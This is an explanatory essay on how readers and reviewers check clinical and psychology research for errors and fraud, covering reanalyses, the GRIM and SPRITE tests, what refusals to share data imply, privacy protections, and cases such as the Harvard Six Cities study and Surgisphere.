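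In 2015, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using individual records that GSK had let them examine. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20 across the three groups). None of the other outcomes that Keller and colleagues had specified in advance showed a benefit either. They had based their favourable conclusion on measures that were not in the original plan, which a reader could have found by comparing the paper with the study protocol, without any patient records.

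On harms, the 2001 article mentioned suicidal thoughts or gestures in five patients on paroxetine, under the label "emotional lability", whereas Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour. The company's database was not enough to find them, so the team also had to use the forms that doctors had filled in during the trial. There were about 77,000 pages of these, and the team read the forms of only 93 patients, chosen mainly because they had left the trial early or become suicidal. Deciding which events count as suicidal involves judgement, and some members of the team had acted as experts for people suing the manufacturer. But anyone who doubts their count can now compare it with the original count for the same patients.

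Reanalyses as dramatic as this are unusual. In a search reported in *JAMA* in 2014, Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues found only 37 published reanalyses of randomised trials. In 13 (35%), the reanalysts disagreed with the original conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. They concluded that doctors should treat more patients in nine cases, fewer in one, and different patients in three.

These results do not show that a third of all trials would fail reanalysis. Researchers have more reason to publish a reanalysis if it reaches a new conclusion, and some of these were attempts to find other patients whom the treatment could help. Eighteen used different statistical methods and twelve defined or measured the outcome differently, so a new conclusion did not necessarily mean that the old one was wrong. Only five of the 37 came from teams with no member of the original group. Ioannidis,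 who worked on the study with Ebrahim, notes in his editorial that reanalyses have mostly confirmed the results of trials from journals that require authors to share data. Those trials are probably better than average, since their authors knew that others might check them.

### What a check of the records can prove

Carlisle relied on experience and a great deal of patience. The IPD Integrity Tool, whose name refers to individual participant data, turns this sort of inspection into a list of 31 items, so that a less experienced reviewer can do it. Some of the items need only the published paper. The rest need the records and cover the following problems:

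- Unusual patterns, such as repeated rows or too many values ending in the same digit.
- Baseline differences between the groups that are too large or too small for random assignment.
- Missing correlations. Taller people tend to be heavier, but someone who invents a column of heights and a column of weights separately will probably lose the connection.
- Impossible dates. The Elgazzar file had a patient leaving hospital on 31 June.
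- Odd sequences of assignment to the groups, for example 20 patients in a row receiving the same treatment.
- Conflicts within the file, or between the file and the paper or trial registration.
- Values or results that are medically implausible.

Reviewers rate each item as having no, minor or major problems, and exclude a trial if it has many or major problems that the authors cannot resolve. The developers tried the tool on 73 trials. In a separate test, it identified all five trials that journal editors already knew to have serious problems. But that test was small, and a tool that caught only half of such trials would still catch all five about 3% of the time. The trials that editors know about are also likely to be the obvious ones.

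Passing these checks does not prove that the records are genuine. A competent fraudster could take real patients' records from another study, add a small random amount to each value, and improve the outcomes of the treated group. The correlations would remain and no row would repeat. In 2023, three Italian eye surgeons had GPT-4 invent a data set in which one operation outperformed another. Statisticians who examined it found too many ages ending in 7 or 8 and no correlation between measurements before and after surgery. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and a fraudster could give a newer one the checklist and ask for data that pass.

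Ioannidis adds that a shared file is the final version of data that researchers may have cleaned many times. It can't show whether staff kept the next assignment hidden, whether patients guessed their treatment, or whether anybody attended the visits. Only an audit of hospital files and consent forms could establish much of that. A failed check is therefore much more informative than a passed one, though it may concern only part of the data. The researchers behind one trial that Carlisle examined blamed an uncredited medical student, who they said had made up data for them.

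### Testing whether a mean is possible

Readers can sometimes catch an error without individual records. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19. Either the mean or the sample size is wrong, or the paper misdescribes the data. Brown and his colleague James Heathers named this check the GRIM test, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

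The test can expose an unreported exclusion. Suppose a researcher removed one of 28 people but still reported a sample size of 28. If the remaining 27 people's whole-number answers added up to 140, the mean would be 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. No set of 28 whole-number answers can produce that reported mean.

But a typing mistake could produce it too. With 28 answers, 72 of the 100 pairs of digits after the decimal point are impossible, and 20 of those 72 become possible with 27 answers. If all 72 are equally likely, a random typing mistake that fails the test has a 28% chance of looking like a single exclusion, and a 64% chance of looking like one, two or three exclusions. Five separate means in a table that were all impossible with 28 answers but possible with 27 would be better evidence of an exclusion, because five unrelated typing mistakes that failed the test would all fit 27 answers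 only about 0.2% of the time.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and could apply the test to 71. Of those 71, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for data and received it for nine papers, all of which had at least one reporting error. Most of these errors were probably innocent. A common cause is that someone skipped a question, so the mean for that question comes from fewer people than the paper states.

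The test works only for small samples of whole numbers. With 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimal places is possible. If the mean combines several questions, each person's answer to each question counts, so 28 people who each answer four questions supply 112 answers. The test also works on percentages, including scores in AI evaluations. A model that attempts 60 questions once each cannot get 72.5% of them right, since 43 correct answers make 71.7% and 44 make 73.3%. The score is possible if the evaluators ran every question twice (87 out of 120) or left out nine questions (37 out of 51), and a reader would want to know which.

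### Reconstructing data from a mean and a spread

A mean can be possible while the spread reported beside it is not. If all the values lie between a minimum and a maximum, the standard deviation is largest when every value is at one end or the other. That limit is approximately

√[(mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean)]

The Elgazzar preprint gave a mean hospital stay of 18 days for the control group with severe illness, with a range of 9 to 25 days and a standard deviation of 8. With that mean and range, the standard deviation can be at most about √(9 × 7), or 7.9, where 9 and 7 are the distances in days from the mean to the two ends of the range. To produce the reported figure, nearly all the patients would have had to stay either 9 days or 25.

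Heathers, Brown and colleagues developed a program called SPRITE that constructs possible data sets matching a published mean and standard deviation. It starts with whole numbers that have the right mean, then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches. Running it many times produces many possible data sets. None is necessarily the real one, but if all of them look absurd, the published figures are probably wrong.

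Brown used SPRITE on the hospital stays and got the two spikes at 9 and 25 days. A reader pointed out that he had treated the standard deviation as exactly 8.0, but the preprint gave it as a whole number, so it could have been anything from 7.5 to 8.5. Brown corrected the post the next day with a less extreme example. He still thought the pattern unlikely to reflect real patients, and the arithmetic supports him, because even with the most favourable rounding, at least 80 of the 100 patients must have stayed at most 11 days or at least 23. Anyone could have calculated this from the preprint without guessing a password.

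### Testing whether the groups are too different, or too alike

Because randomised groups differ at the start only by chance, tests comparing them on each baseline characteristic, such as age or weight, should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The groups are suspiciously different if most of a trial's p-values are tiny, and suspiciously alike if most are near 1, perhaps because someone invented the averages and underestimated how much they would vary by chance. Carlisle combines the p-values for all the continuous characteristics into a single p-value for the trial.

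The method's best-known success involved errors in assigning participants to diets, not fraud. PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a combined p-value below 10⁻²¹. The investigators discovered that some sites had assigned whole households or clinics to the same diet instead of assigning each person separately. They retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis.

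False alarms are common because this way of combining p-values assumes the characteristics are independent. Suppose a trial reports five measures of body size that are so closely related that they are effectively one. In 10% of honest trials, that one measure would have a p-value of 0.1 or lower. If its p-value is 0.1, all five p-values are 0.1, and Stouffer's method, a standard way of combining p-values, turns them into about 0.002. Among honest trials like this, 15% would have a combined p-value below 0.01, rather than the 1% expected if the measures were independent.

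A wrong label can also cause a false alarm. Some papers report the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, but label it the standard deviation. In a group of 100 people, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a reader who believes the label will think an ordinary difference between the groups is ten times as large, relative to the spread of individual results, as it really is.

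The test also misses most false data. In Carlisle's study, 25 of the 526 trials had a combined p-value below 0.01, when chance would produce about five. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data were among them, so a journal that requested records only after such a result would have missed the other 61. He found nothing false in the remaining 13 trials with low p-values, although he may have overlooked something. Low p-values prompted most of his requests for records in the first two years, when eight of the 16 spreadsheets he obtained contained false data.

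## What a refusal to share data tells a reader

A refusal to share data counts against a study only to the extent that researchers refuse more often when their studies are unsound. Carlisle found false data far more often when he had individual records, so a reader might well suspect researchers who withhold theirs, but honest researchers also refuse, sometimes to protect patients' privacy and sometimes because they are busy or have lost the file.

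### How much a refusal should change a reader's mind

Suppose that 10% of the studies in a field are unsound, meaning that anyone who saw the data would reject the main result, and that researchers withhold the data for 95% of these. The table shows what this implies for 1,000 studies, depending on how often researchers also withhold the data for sound studies. All of these rates are assumptions.

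| | 70% of sound studies withhold | 20% of sound studies withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound studies without data | 95 | 95 |
| Sound studies without data | 630 | 180 |
| Chance that a study without data is unsound | 13% | 35% |
| Chance that a study with data is unsound | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Where most researchers withhold data, a refusal raises the chance of unsoundness only from 10% to 13%. Where most share, the same refusal raises it to 35%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds:

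odds of unsoundness after a refusal = odds before × (share of unsound studies that withhold / share of sound studies that withhold)

The odds before the refusal are 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is 95/70, or about 1.4, in the first field and 95/20, or about 4.8, in the second.

Readers rarely know what share of sound studies, or of unsound ones, have their data withheld, but they may know how often authors withhold data overall. Even if every unsound study is among those without data, the chance that a study without data is unsound cannot exceed the share of all studies that are unsound divided by the share whose data are withheld.

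In biomedicine, a refusal to share data can only slightly raise the chance that a paper is unsound, because few authors share data when asked. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles from BioMed Central journals. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When asked, 254 replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied it. If 10% of these papers were unsound, the chance for a paper without data would be at most 10.7%, even if every unsound paper were among those that withheld data. Gabelica and colleagues also concluded that authors who promise to share data comply no more often than authors who don't, so the promise means little.

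*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes a similar exercise, in which the researchers obtained data for only four of 130 trials. Another four authors agreed to share but never sent anything. Of the 11 who gave reasons for declining, five lacked ethics approval for sharing, three cited a lack of understanding of the project, two were already sharing with another team, and one had no time. None of these reasons suggests a bad trial, although an author with something to hide could give any of them.

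In some psychology journals, sharing data is the norm. In *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology*, Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017) looked at *Judgment and Decision Making*, whose editors began encouraging authors to submit their data in 2011. The share of articles with published data rose from 9% to 87%, while in a similar journal without such a policy it stayed below 2%. After the change, only 17 of the 135 articles they checked lacked data. If 10% of the 135 were unsound, the chance that one of those 17 was unsound could be as high as 79%, which assumes that all the unsound articles lacked data. Even though 79% is only an upper limit, a reader has much more reason to ask for an explanation of missing data here than in a journal where few authors share it.

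Nuijten and colleagues also cite a finding that the odds of obtaining a study's data on request fall by 17% a year as the study ages. If authors have an even chance of producing the data for a new paper, they have about a 13% chance ten years later.

### Why silence does not give bad studies away

Economic theory suggests that refusals could be much more revealing than this. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know the quality of their goods will disclose it without any law that makes them. Applied to researchers and their data, the argument has five premises:

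1. The authors know how good their study is.
2. They can prove it by sharing the data, which costs them nothing, and they cannot fake the data.
3. Readers know that the authors have the data.
4. The authors want readers to rate the study as highly as possible.
5. Readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and authors expect them to.

Suppose that studies have a quality from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each level. If nobody shared data, readers would rate every study at the average, 3. Researchers with studies rated 4 or 5 would do better by sharing, so they share. The studies that still withhold data are rated 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so researchers with studies rated 3 share as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives researchers with studies rated 2 a reason to share. In the end only the studies rated 1 withhold data, and readers are right to assume that a study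 that withholds data is of the lowest quality.

The argument fails if sharing takes a lot of work. Cleaning a file, writing a guide to its variables and removing patients' names can take weeks. Suppose authors mind this work as much as losing 1.25 points of their rating. Authors rated 5 and 4 still share, but those rated 3 would end up with the equivalent of 1.75 by sharing, compared with 2 by staying silent. The process stops there, so the studies with withheld data include ordinary ones.

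It also fails if readers don't know whether the data still exist. Suppose half of all authors, good and bad alike, have lost their data. The silent group will always include some good studies, and authors at 1 and 2 who still have their data can hide among them. Readers who understand this would rate a silent study at about 2.6, so an author at 2 gains by claiming that the hard disk failed. Such claims are believable because researchers do lose data. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) cites a survey of 192 Dutch psychologists in which only a third said they archived their data, and many of those just kept the files on their current computer.

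Readers may not be suspicious enough of withheld data, even when sharing it takes no effort and everyone knows it exists. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. In theory, guessers should have taken silence to mean a 1, but they tended to guess too high. The players who hid low numbers expected this, so silence was a sensible choice for them. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round, but readers of research seldom get such feedback.

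The first premise also holds less well in research, because authors who have made an honest mistake usually don't know about it. Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, notes that researchers may fear that others will find errors in their data, and that they can lose a job or funding over a retraction even if the error was honest. Careful researchers may feel this fear more than careless ones, in which case readers could infer even less about quality from a refusal.

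### Whether weaker studies are withheld more often

Nobody can directly compare the quality of shared and withheld data, so Wicherts and colleagues looked for errors that were visible in the published papers. A paper that reports a standard statistical test usually gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the sample size) and the p-value. A reader can recalculate the p-value from the other two and check whether it matches the reported one.

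In 2005, Wicherts was part of a team that asked for the data behind 141 psychology papers. All the authors had signed an agreement to share data for this purpose, but 73% did not. The later study covers 49 of these papers, from two journals. For 21 papers, the authors had shared at least some data. Among the authors contacted about the other 28, 13 never answered, three said they had lost the data or had no time to prepare it, and 12 promised to send it later but had not done so six years on. So there were very few outright refusals.

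The papers without shared data contained 51% of the 1,148 significant results but 73% of the errors (36 of 49). Their evidence was also weaker on average. Of their significant p-values, 16.7% were between 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 9.1% in the papers with shared data. Seven papers reported at least one result as significant that was not significant when recalculated, and none of the seven had shared data (p = 0.015).

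Authors who knew of such errors would have had a motive to withhold their data, but Wicherts and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation. Researchers who keep their files in order may make fewer mistakes and find it easier to share their data. The calculation above holds under either explanation, because a refusal is still a sign of errors if disorganised researchers make more of them and share less.

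Later studies found little or no sign of a link between withholding data and statistical errors. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, repeated the original analysis with the same result, then applied it to 286 papers from 2012 whose authors had also received a request for data. Papers with shared data had 17% fewer errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original study had found 56% fewer. Nuijten and colleagues compared articles with and without published data in several journals and found no consistent difference in errors.

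The published counts are enough to calculate the ratio in Bayes' rule for serious errors, meaning those that change whether a result is significant.

| | Data withheld, papers with a serious error | Data withheld, other papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicherts and colleagues | 7 of 7 (100%) | 21 of 42 (50%) | 2.0 |
| Nuijten and colleagues | 573 of 632 (91%) | 5,473 of 5,989 (91%) | 1.0 |
| Claesen and colleagues | 14 of 21 (67%) | 164 of 265 (62%) | 1.1 |

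If data are withheld twice as often for papers with serious errors as for other papers, a refusal raises a 10% chance of a serious error to 18%. If they are withheld 1.1 times as often, a refusal raises it to 11%. The higher ratio depends on seven papers with serious errors, all of which had their data withheld. If the true rate of withholding for such papers were 67%, as Claesen and colleagues found, there would still be about a 6% chance of seven refusals out of seven. However, their replication is not precise enough to exclude a ratio of about 1.5.

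Nuijten and colleagues' figures are less relevant to refusals, because they counted data as withheld if the authors had not published it, whether or not anybody had asked for it. Their general result had one exception. Of the 106 articles that reported a p-value as below 0.05 when it should have been 0.06, only seven (6.6%) had published data, compared with 8.6% of articles without serious errors. This could be a sign of deliberate rounding, but seven is a small number, and Nuijten and colleagues advise caution.

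The result also depends on how researchers look for errors. Wicherts and colleagues checked the papers by hand. When Claesen and colleagues instead used results from an automatic program, statcheck, for the same papers, those with shared data had slightly more errors, though again the difference could be chance. Statcheck misses results in unusual formats and flags some correct ones, and nobody had removed its false alarms in this case. Still, a reader can't rely on a link that changes direction with the method of counting.

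None of these studies tests whether fraudsters withhold data more often. Someone who invents a data set and analyses it with ordinary software will report p-values that match perfectly. Neither Wicherts and colleagues nor Claesen and colleagues named the authors who had refused, because their ethics committees did not allow it. Wicherts did send his data to Claesen's team on request, which allowed them to confirm his result.

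### Requests made on suspicion

In *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020), Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, reports that he handled 180 manuscripts and requested raw data for 41, usually because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41 without providing the data. Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data he received were inadequate, and accepted one. He suspects that in some cases the data had never existed.

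This is stronger evidence than an unanswered email from a stranger, because Miyakawa already had grounds for doubt and the authors, who wanted him to publish their work, had good reason to cooperate. If a reader starts out thinking a study has a 50% chance of being unsound, even the weak ratio of 1.4 raises that to 58%, and a ratio of 4.8 raises it to 83%.

But Miyakawa did not make this request for the other 139 manuscripts, so nobody knows what share of sound studies would have failed it. That share may not be small. Miyakawa wanted images of entire western blots (a test for proteins), the numbers for every sample, exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests. Authors could avoid this work by going to another journal, and 14 of the 40 unsuccessful manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. Twelve were in journals that required or recommended sharing data on request. When Miyakawa asked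 for the data from those twelve, ten authors did not reply, one sent a single sample per condition when there should have been six, and one declined because the data contained new findings.

Miyakawa also polled researchers on Twitter about a similar hypothetical case. About 53% of 227 life scientists guessed that authors had fabricated data in more than two-thirds of such manuscripts. From this and a second poll, he roughly estimates that over a quarter of all 180 manuscripts might involve fabrication. He admits this is speculation, and readers should give it no weight. The best evidence in his article comes from data that authors did send. In seven cases it did not match the results in the manuscript, and in two he found duplicated images or inappropriate cutting and pasting.

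Editors sometimes treat a failure to produce data as decisive when it follows a specific concern. In April 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted a 2021 mouse study by Bist, Chaudhary and Bhatt after someone raised concerns that parts of two images appeared to overlap. According to the *Retraction Note*, the authors could not supply the original images or the measurements from them, and the first author said that some of the data were lost. The editors said they no longer had confidence in the data, but did not allege misconduct. Their decision seems right because, although losing five-year-old files is common, nobody could resolve the doubt about the images without them.

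### Trust when nobody can check everything

Miyakawa wants journals to replace what he calls a "trust-me" system with one that requires raw data. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) and *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that science cannot do without trust. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took too much work and too many kinds of expertise for any of them to do alone, so each had to take colleagues' word for most of the evidence. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it oneself, none of the authors would know their own result.

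Hardwig concluded that people can know things through testimony, provided the witness is honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own competence. Even with all the raw data from a mouse experiment, a reader still relies on whoever measured the mice. On this view, "no raw data, no science" is too strong, and a refusal matters mainly for what it suggests about the witness. An author who promptly explains that the consent forms forbid sharing has behaved as an honest and careful person would, while one who promises the data and then stops replying has given readers a little less reason for trust.

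However, the physicists in Hardwig's example could question one another and knew something about each other's track records. Most readers of a published paper know nothing about its authors, so they have less basis for trust and benefit more from independent checks.

Openness supplies such checks only for people who can use it. Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more openness need not produce more trust. It can give people a great deal of information they cannot assess, and deceivers can appear very open. People need a way to judge whether a particular claim or person deserves their trust.

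Nuijten and colleagues found that 134 of the 462 PLOS articles that promised published data (29%) did not provide it, so even the promise needed checking. Published data did help in the case of an article that *Judgment and Decision Making* retracted, because someone with the right skills examined the data and found anomalies. For a reader who cannot analyse a spreadsheet, a report that an independent statistician obtained the data and reached the same result is more useful than a link to the file. By the same reasoning, authors who refuse to share data with a qualified statistician who has offered to keep it confidential give readers more cause for concern than authors who merely decline to put the file online.

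## Privacy, and checking by outsiders with access

Researchers who refuse to publish individual records often cite privacy. Deleting the names may not protect people, because a few ordinary facts about a person are often enough to find that person's record.

### Why removing names is not enough

The table shows made-up records from a health study in a small town, with the names removed.

| Record | Sex | Age | Job | Diagnosis |
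|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 52 | Teacher | Alcohol dependence |
| 2 | Male | 57 | Teacher | None |
| 3 | Male | 52 | Driver | Diabetes |
| 4 | Male | 57 | Driver | Diabetes |
| 5 | Female | 52 | Teacher | Asthma |
| 6 | Female | 57 | Teacher | None |
| 7 | Female | 52 | Driver | None |
| 8 | Female | 57 | Driver | Depression |

Four of the eight people are male, four are 52 and four are teachers. Any two of these facts together fit two people, but all three fit only record 1. A neighbour who knows that a certain 52-year-old male teacher took part can learn from that record that he is dependent on alcohol.

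Real files are larger, but they contain more facts about each person. For people under 80, there are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If a postcode area has 10,000 residents spread evenly over these combinations, about 84% have a combination that nobody else in the area has. Anyone with a list of names, addresses and birth dates, which some American voter rolls include, could match names to most of the records. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, used the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find the state governor's medical records in a supposedly anonymous file on state employees.

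Small-cell suppression, a simple protection for published tables, hides any count below a threshold, often five. In the VIGOR trial, the four heart attacks on naproxen would appear only as "1 to 4". With 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and almost equal follow-up, a reader could work out only that the relative risk was between 5 and 20. The publisher would also have to hide the total of 24, or readers could subtract 20 from it to get the hidden count. Serious side effects are often rare, so this method tends to hide the counts that matter most for safety.

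A file is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying facts in it matches at least k records. Replacing both ages in the table with "50 to 59" makes it 2-anonymous, and the neighbour can no longer tell which of the two male teachers is dependent on alcohol. But anyone who knows that a male driver is in the table can still learn that he has diabetes, because both male drivers have it. The analyst also loses the exact ages. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so a 59-year-old is about twice as likely to die in a given year as a 50-year-old. If one city's participants were mostly at the top of the age band and another's at the bottom, an analyst could mistake the effect of age for an effect of the city.

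Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to each published result. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what the public sees:

probability of a result with the person's record ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

Adding or removing any one person's record must not change the probability of any possible result by more than a factor set by ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy. The maximum factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

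The noise usually added to a count of patients has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. In a trial with 30 heart attacks in one group and 50 in the other, an ε of 1 adds a typical error of 1.4 patients to each count, which hardly matters. With an ε of 0.1, the typical error is 14 patients in each count and 20 in the difference between them, which is as large as the difference itself. Privacy losses also add up. An analyst who wants ten counts covering the same patients, with a total ε of 1, can use an ε of only 0.1 for each, and a thorough reanalysis needs far more than ten results.

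These methods also remove much of the evidence of fraud. Grouping the ages by decade would have hidden the surplus of even-numbered ages in the ivermectin file, and releasing only noisy totals would have hidden the copied rows. Somebody usually has to see the original records to check whether they are genuine.

### The Harvard Six Cities study

In the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers began following 8,111 adults in six American cities. They recorded each person's smoking, education, weight and exposure to dust at work, measured the air in each city, and tracked deaths for 14 to 16 years. In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that, after adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted (95% interval 1.08 to 1.47). The link was strongest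 for fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across.

In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a new limit on fine particles, based partly on this study and partly on a larger one that used American Cancer Society data. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the underlying records. Some people argued that the public was entitled to any data produced with federal money. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and deleting names would not have kept that promise, because a person's town and date of death are often enough to find their obituary.

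Harvard instead asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation in Massachusetts, to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute usually gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither regulators nor industry could easily dismiss it as biased toward the other. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how a panel of nine scientists considered 13 teams and looked for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or work to advance a position on the new limit. The panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

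Krewski's team agreed to keep the data in a secure computing facility, reveal nothing about any individual, and return or destroy its copies afterwards. The institute promised from the start to publish all the analyses and findings. The original researchers answered questions and could comment on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis.

The auditors compared the Six Cities data file with a random sample of 250 participants' questionnaires and 250 death certificates. One original questionnaire and two certificates were missing, and the rest contained few errors. The auditors also found a programming error that had cut short some participants' follow-up. It had removed only about 1% of total follow-up time, but the losses were greatest in Portage and Topeka, two of the cleaner cities, and Watertown had none.

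The auditors could check less of the air pollution data because the original database no longer existed. No record from the time explained which measurements the researchers had discarded. By comparing files, the auditors worked out that the researchers had rejected readings with an unusual balance of coarse and fine particles from 1979 to 1981 but kept such readings from 1982 to 1985. Applying the rule to the later years made little difference except in Topeka, where it changed the average by 15%.

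The American Cancer Society study, with 552,138 adults in 154 cities, had a larger problem with exclusions. Programming errors, which the society had also noticed, had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women, nearly a tenth of all the deaths that should have been in the analysis. Restoring these cases slightly raised the estimated risks of pollution. Krewski's team could not audit this study's pollution data, so it built a new set from government monitoring records and got essentially the same results.

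| Analysis | Death rate in most polluted city relative to least polluted |
|---|---|
| Six Cities, original | 1.26 |
| Six Cities, reanalysis | 1.28 |
| Six Cities, allowing for changes in pollution over time | 1.16 |
| Cancer Society, original | 1.17 |
| Cancer Society, reanalysis | 1.18 |
| Cancer Society, people who did not finish high school | 1.35 |
| Cancer Society, people educated beyond high school | 1.06 |

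The reanalysis reproduced both headline results. It also tested them with dozens of other models, adding variables such as marital status and the dirtiness of people's jobs, and most made little difference. However, allowing for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study reduced the estimate substantially, from 1.32 by a comparable method to 1.16 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.32).

Krewski's team also found that sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was associated with deaths in the Cancer Society study. Including it in the model weakened the association between fine particles and deaths. The team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed and added that no single epidemiological study can establish cause and effect.

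This left little reason to suspect that the data were unsound. It also gave some support to critics who thought that the original studies attributed too much of the harm to fine particles, and they could hardly have got that support without access to the records.

Researchers can also test a disputed result with different data. In 2017, another Harvard group used records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which are more widely available to researchers. The group found that fine particles increased deaths even at levels below the national limit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. This supports the Six Cities study's conclusion, but it cannot show whether the original records were accurate.

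### Surgisphere's refusal

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were giving to patients with covid-19. It suggested that the drugs did not help and might do harm. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. The World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trials because of the findings, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

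More than 100 clinicians and scientists soon signed an open letter questioning the data and asking for independent validation, as CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reports. The other three authors then appointed outside reviewers, with Desai's consent. According to Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Surgisphere would not give the reviewers the full data set, its client contracts or the full report of an audit of the company, saying that this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper about two weeks after publication because they could no longer vouch for the data.

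The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper on heart disease and covid-19 that also used Surgisphere's data. Both retractions came two days after the journals published formal warnings about the papers, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

Harvard had also promised confidentiality, and it kept that promise by holding the reanalysts to the same obligations. Surgisphere's reviewers had planned a private review, so patients' details need not have become public. The reviewers could have checked the client contracts to see whether hospitals had supplied data at all, probably without learning anything about a patient. If the database was real, Surgisphere could have asked a few hospitals to confirm that they took part, even if its clients were nervous.

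This does not prove that Surgisphere invented its data. Large randomised trials later found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital with covid-19, so part of the paper's conclusion was right. But nobody could have known that from the paper once its own authors were unable to verify the source. They also should have sought this verification before publication. By the time they did, the study had already interrupted trials that could answer the question properly.

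### Rules that favour studies with available data

The argument over Six Cities grew into a dispute about which studies American regulators should use. In 2018, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science* proposed ensuring that the data behind studies pivotal to the agency's regulations were publicly available. Opponents called this the "secret science" rule, after what critics of air pollution rules had called studies like Six Cities.

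The final version, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), was milder. It applied to studies of how a pollutant's effect depends on the dose, if they determined the content of an important regulation or official assessment. The agency would give such a study "greater consideration" if independent experts could reanalyse the data and "lesser consideration" if they could not. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program described the rule as giving less weight to studies without public data, but the rule also accepted restricted access for confidential records.

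The EPA's administrator could exempt a study, for example if a third party had already reanalysed it or the researchers had completed the dataset before the rule took effect. The original Six Cities study would have qualified on both grounds, but the administrator, a political appointee, would still have decided whether to exempt it. The rule also listed many factors for staff to weigh but didn't specify how much less "lesser" consideration should be.

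The EPA's rule lasted 26 days. The agency had issued it under its power to manage its own internal affairs, but a federal judge concluded that it went beyond internal procedure. President Biden had taken office by then, and his EPA asked the judge to strike the rule down. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on 1 February. The environmental groups that had sued did not oppose the request, so the court never had to decide whether the policy was good.

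Supporters of the rule had a reasonable case. Companies and their customers can pay a great deal for regulations based on a few studies, so they have an interest in knowing whether those studies are right. The EPA argued that outside experts with the data could find errors and test other assumptions, as Krewski's team had done. In its *Comments on EPA's Final Rule*, the National Association of Scholars welcomed another part of the rule, which made the agency identify the specific studies behind a regulation. The association thought the usual appeal to the "weight of evidence" left too much room for arbitrary judgement.

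Commenters who opposed the rule told the EPA that they saw little evidence of environmental studies failing reanalysis, and some suspected an attempt to suppress research on human health. UCSF PRHE (2018), a University of California programme on health and the environment, objected that the EPA had not analysed the costs and benefits of the original proposal, and that the scientific sources the agency cited did not support it.

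Another objection is that the availability of data depends heavily on what researchers study. A toxicologist can publish every record from an experiment on rats, but researchers who follow thousands of people until they die usually cannot, because of medical privacy. A rule that discounts studies of people for withholding data would push regulators towards animal experiments, even though the question is how pollution affects people. A lack of access is also weak evidence of a flaw in fields where most sound studies withhold their data.

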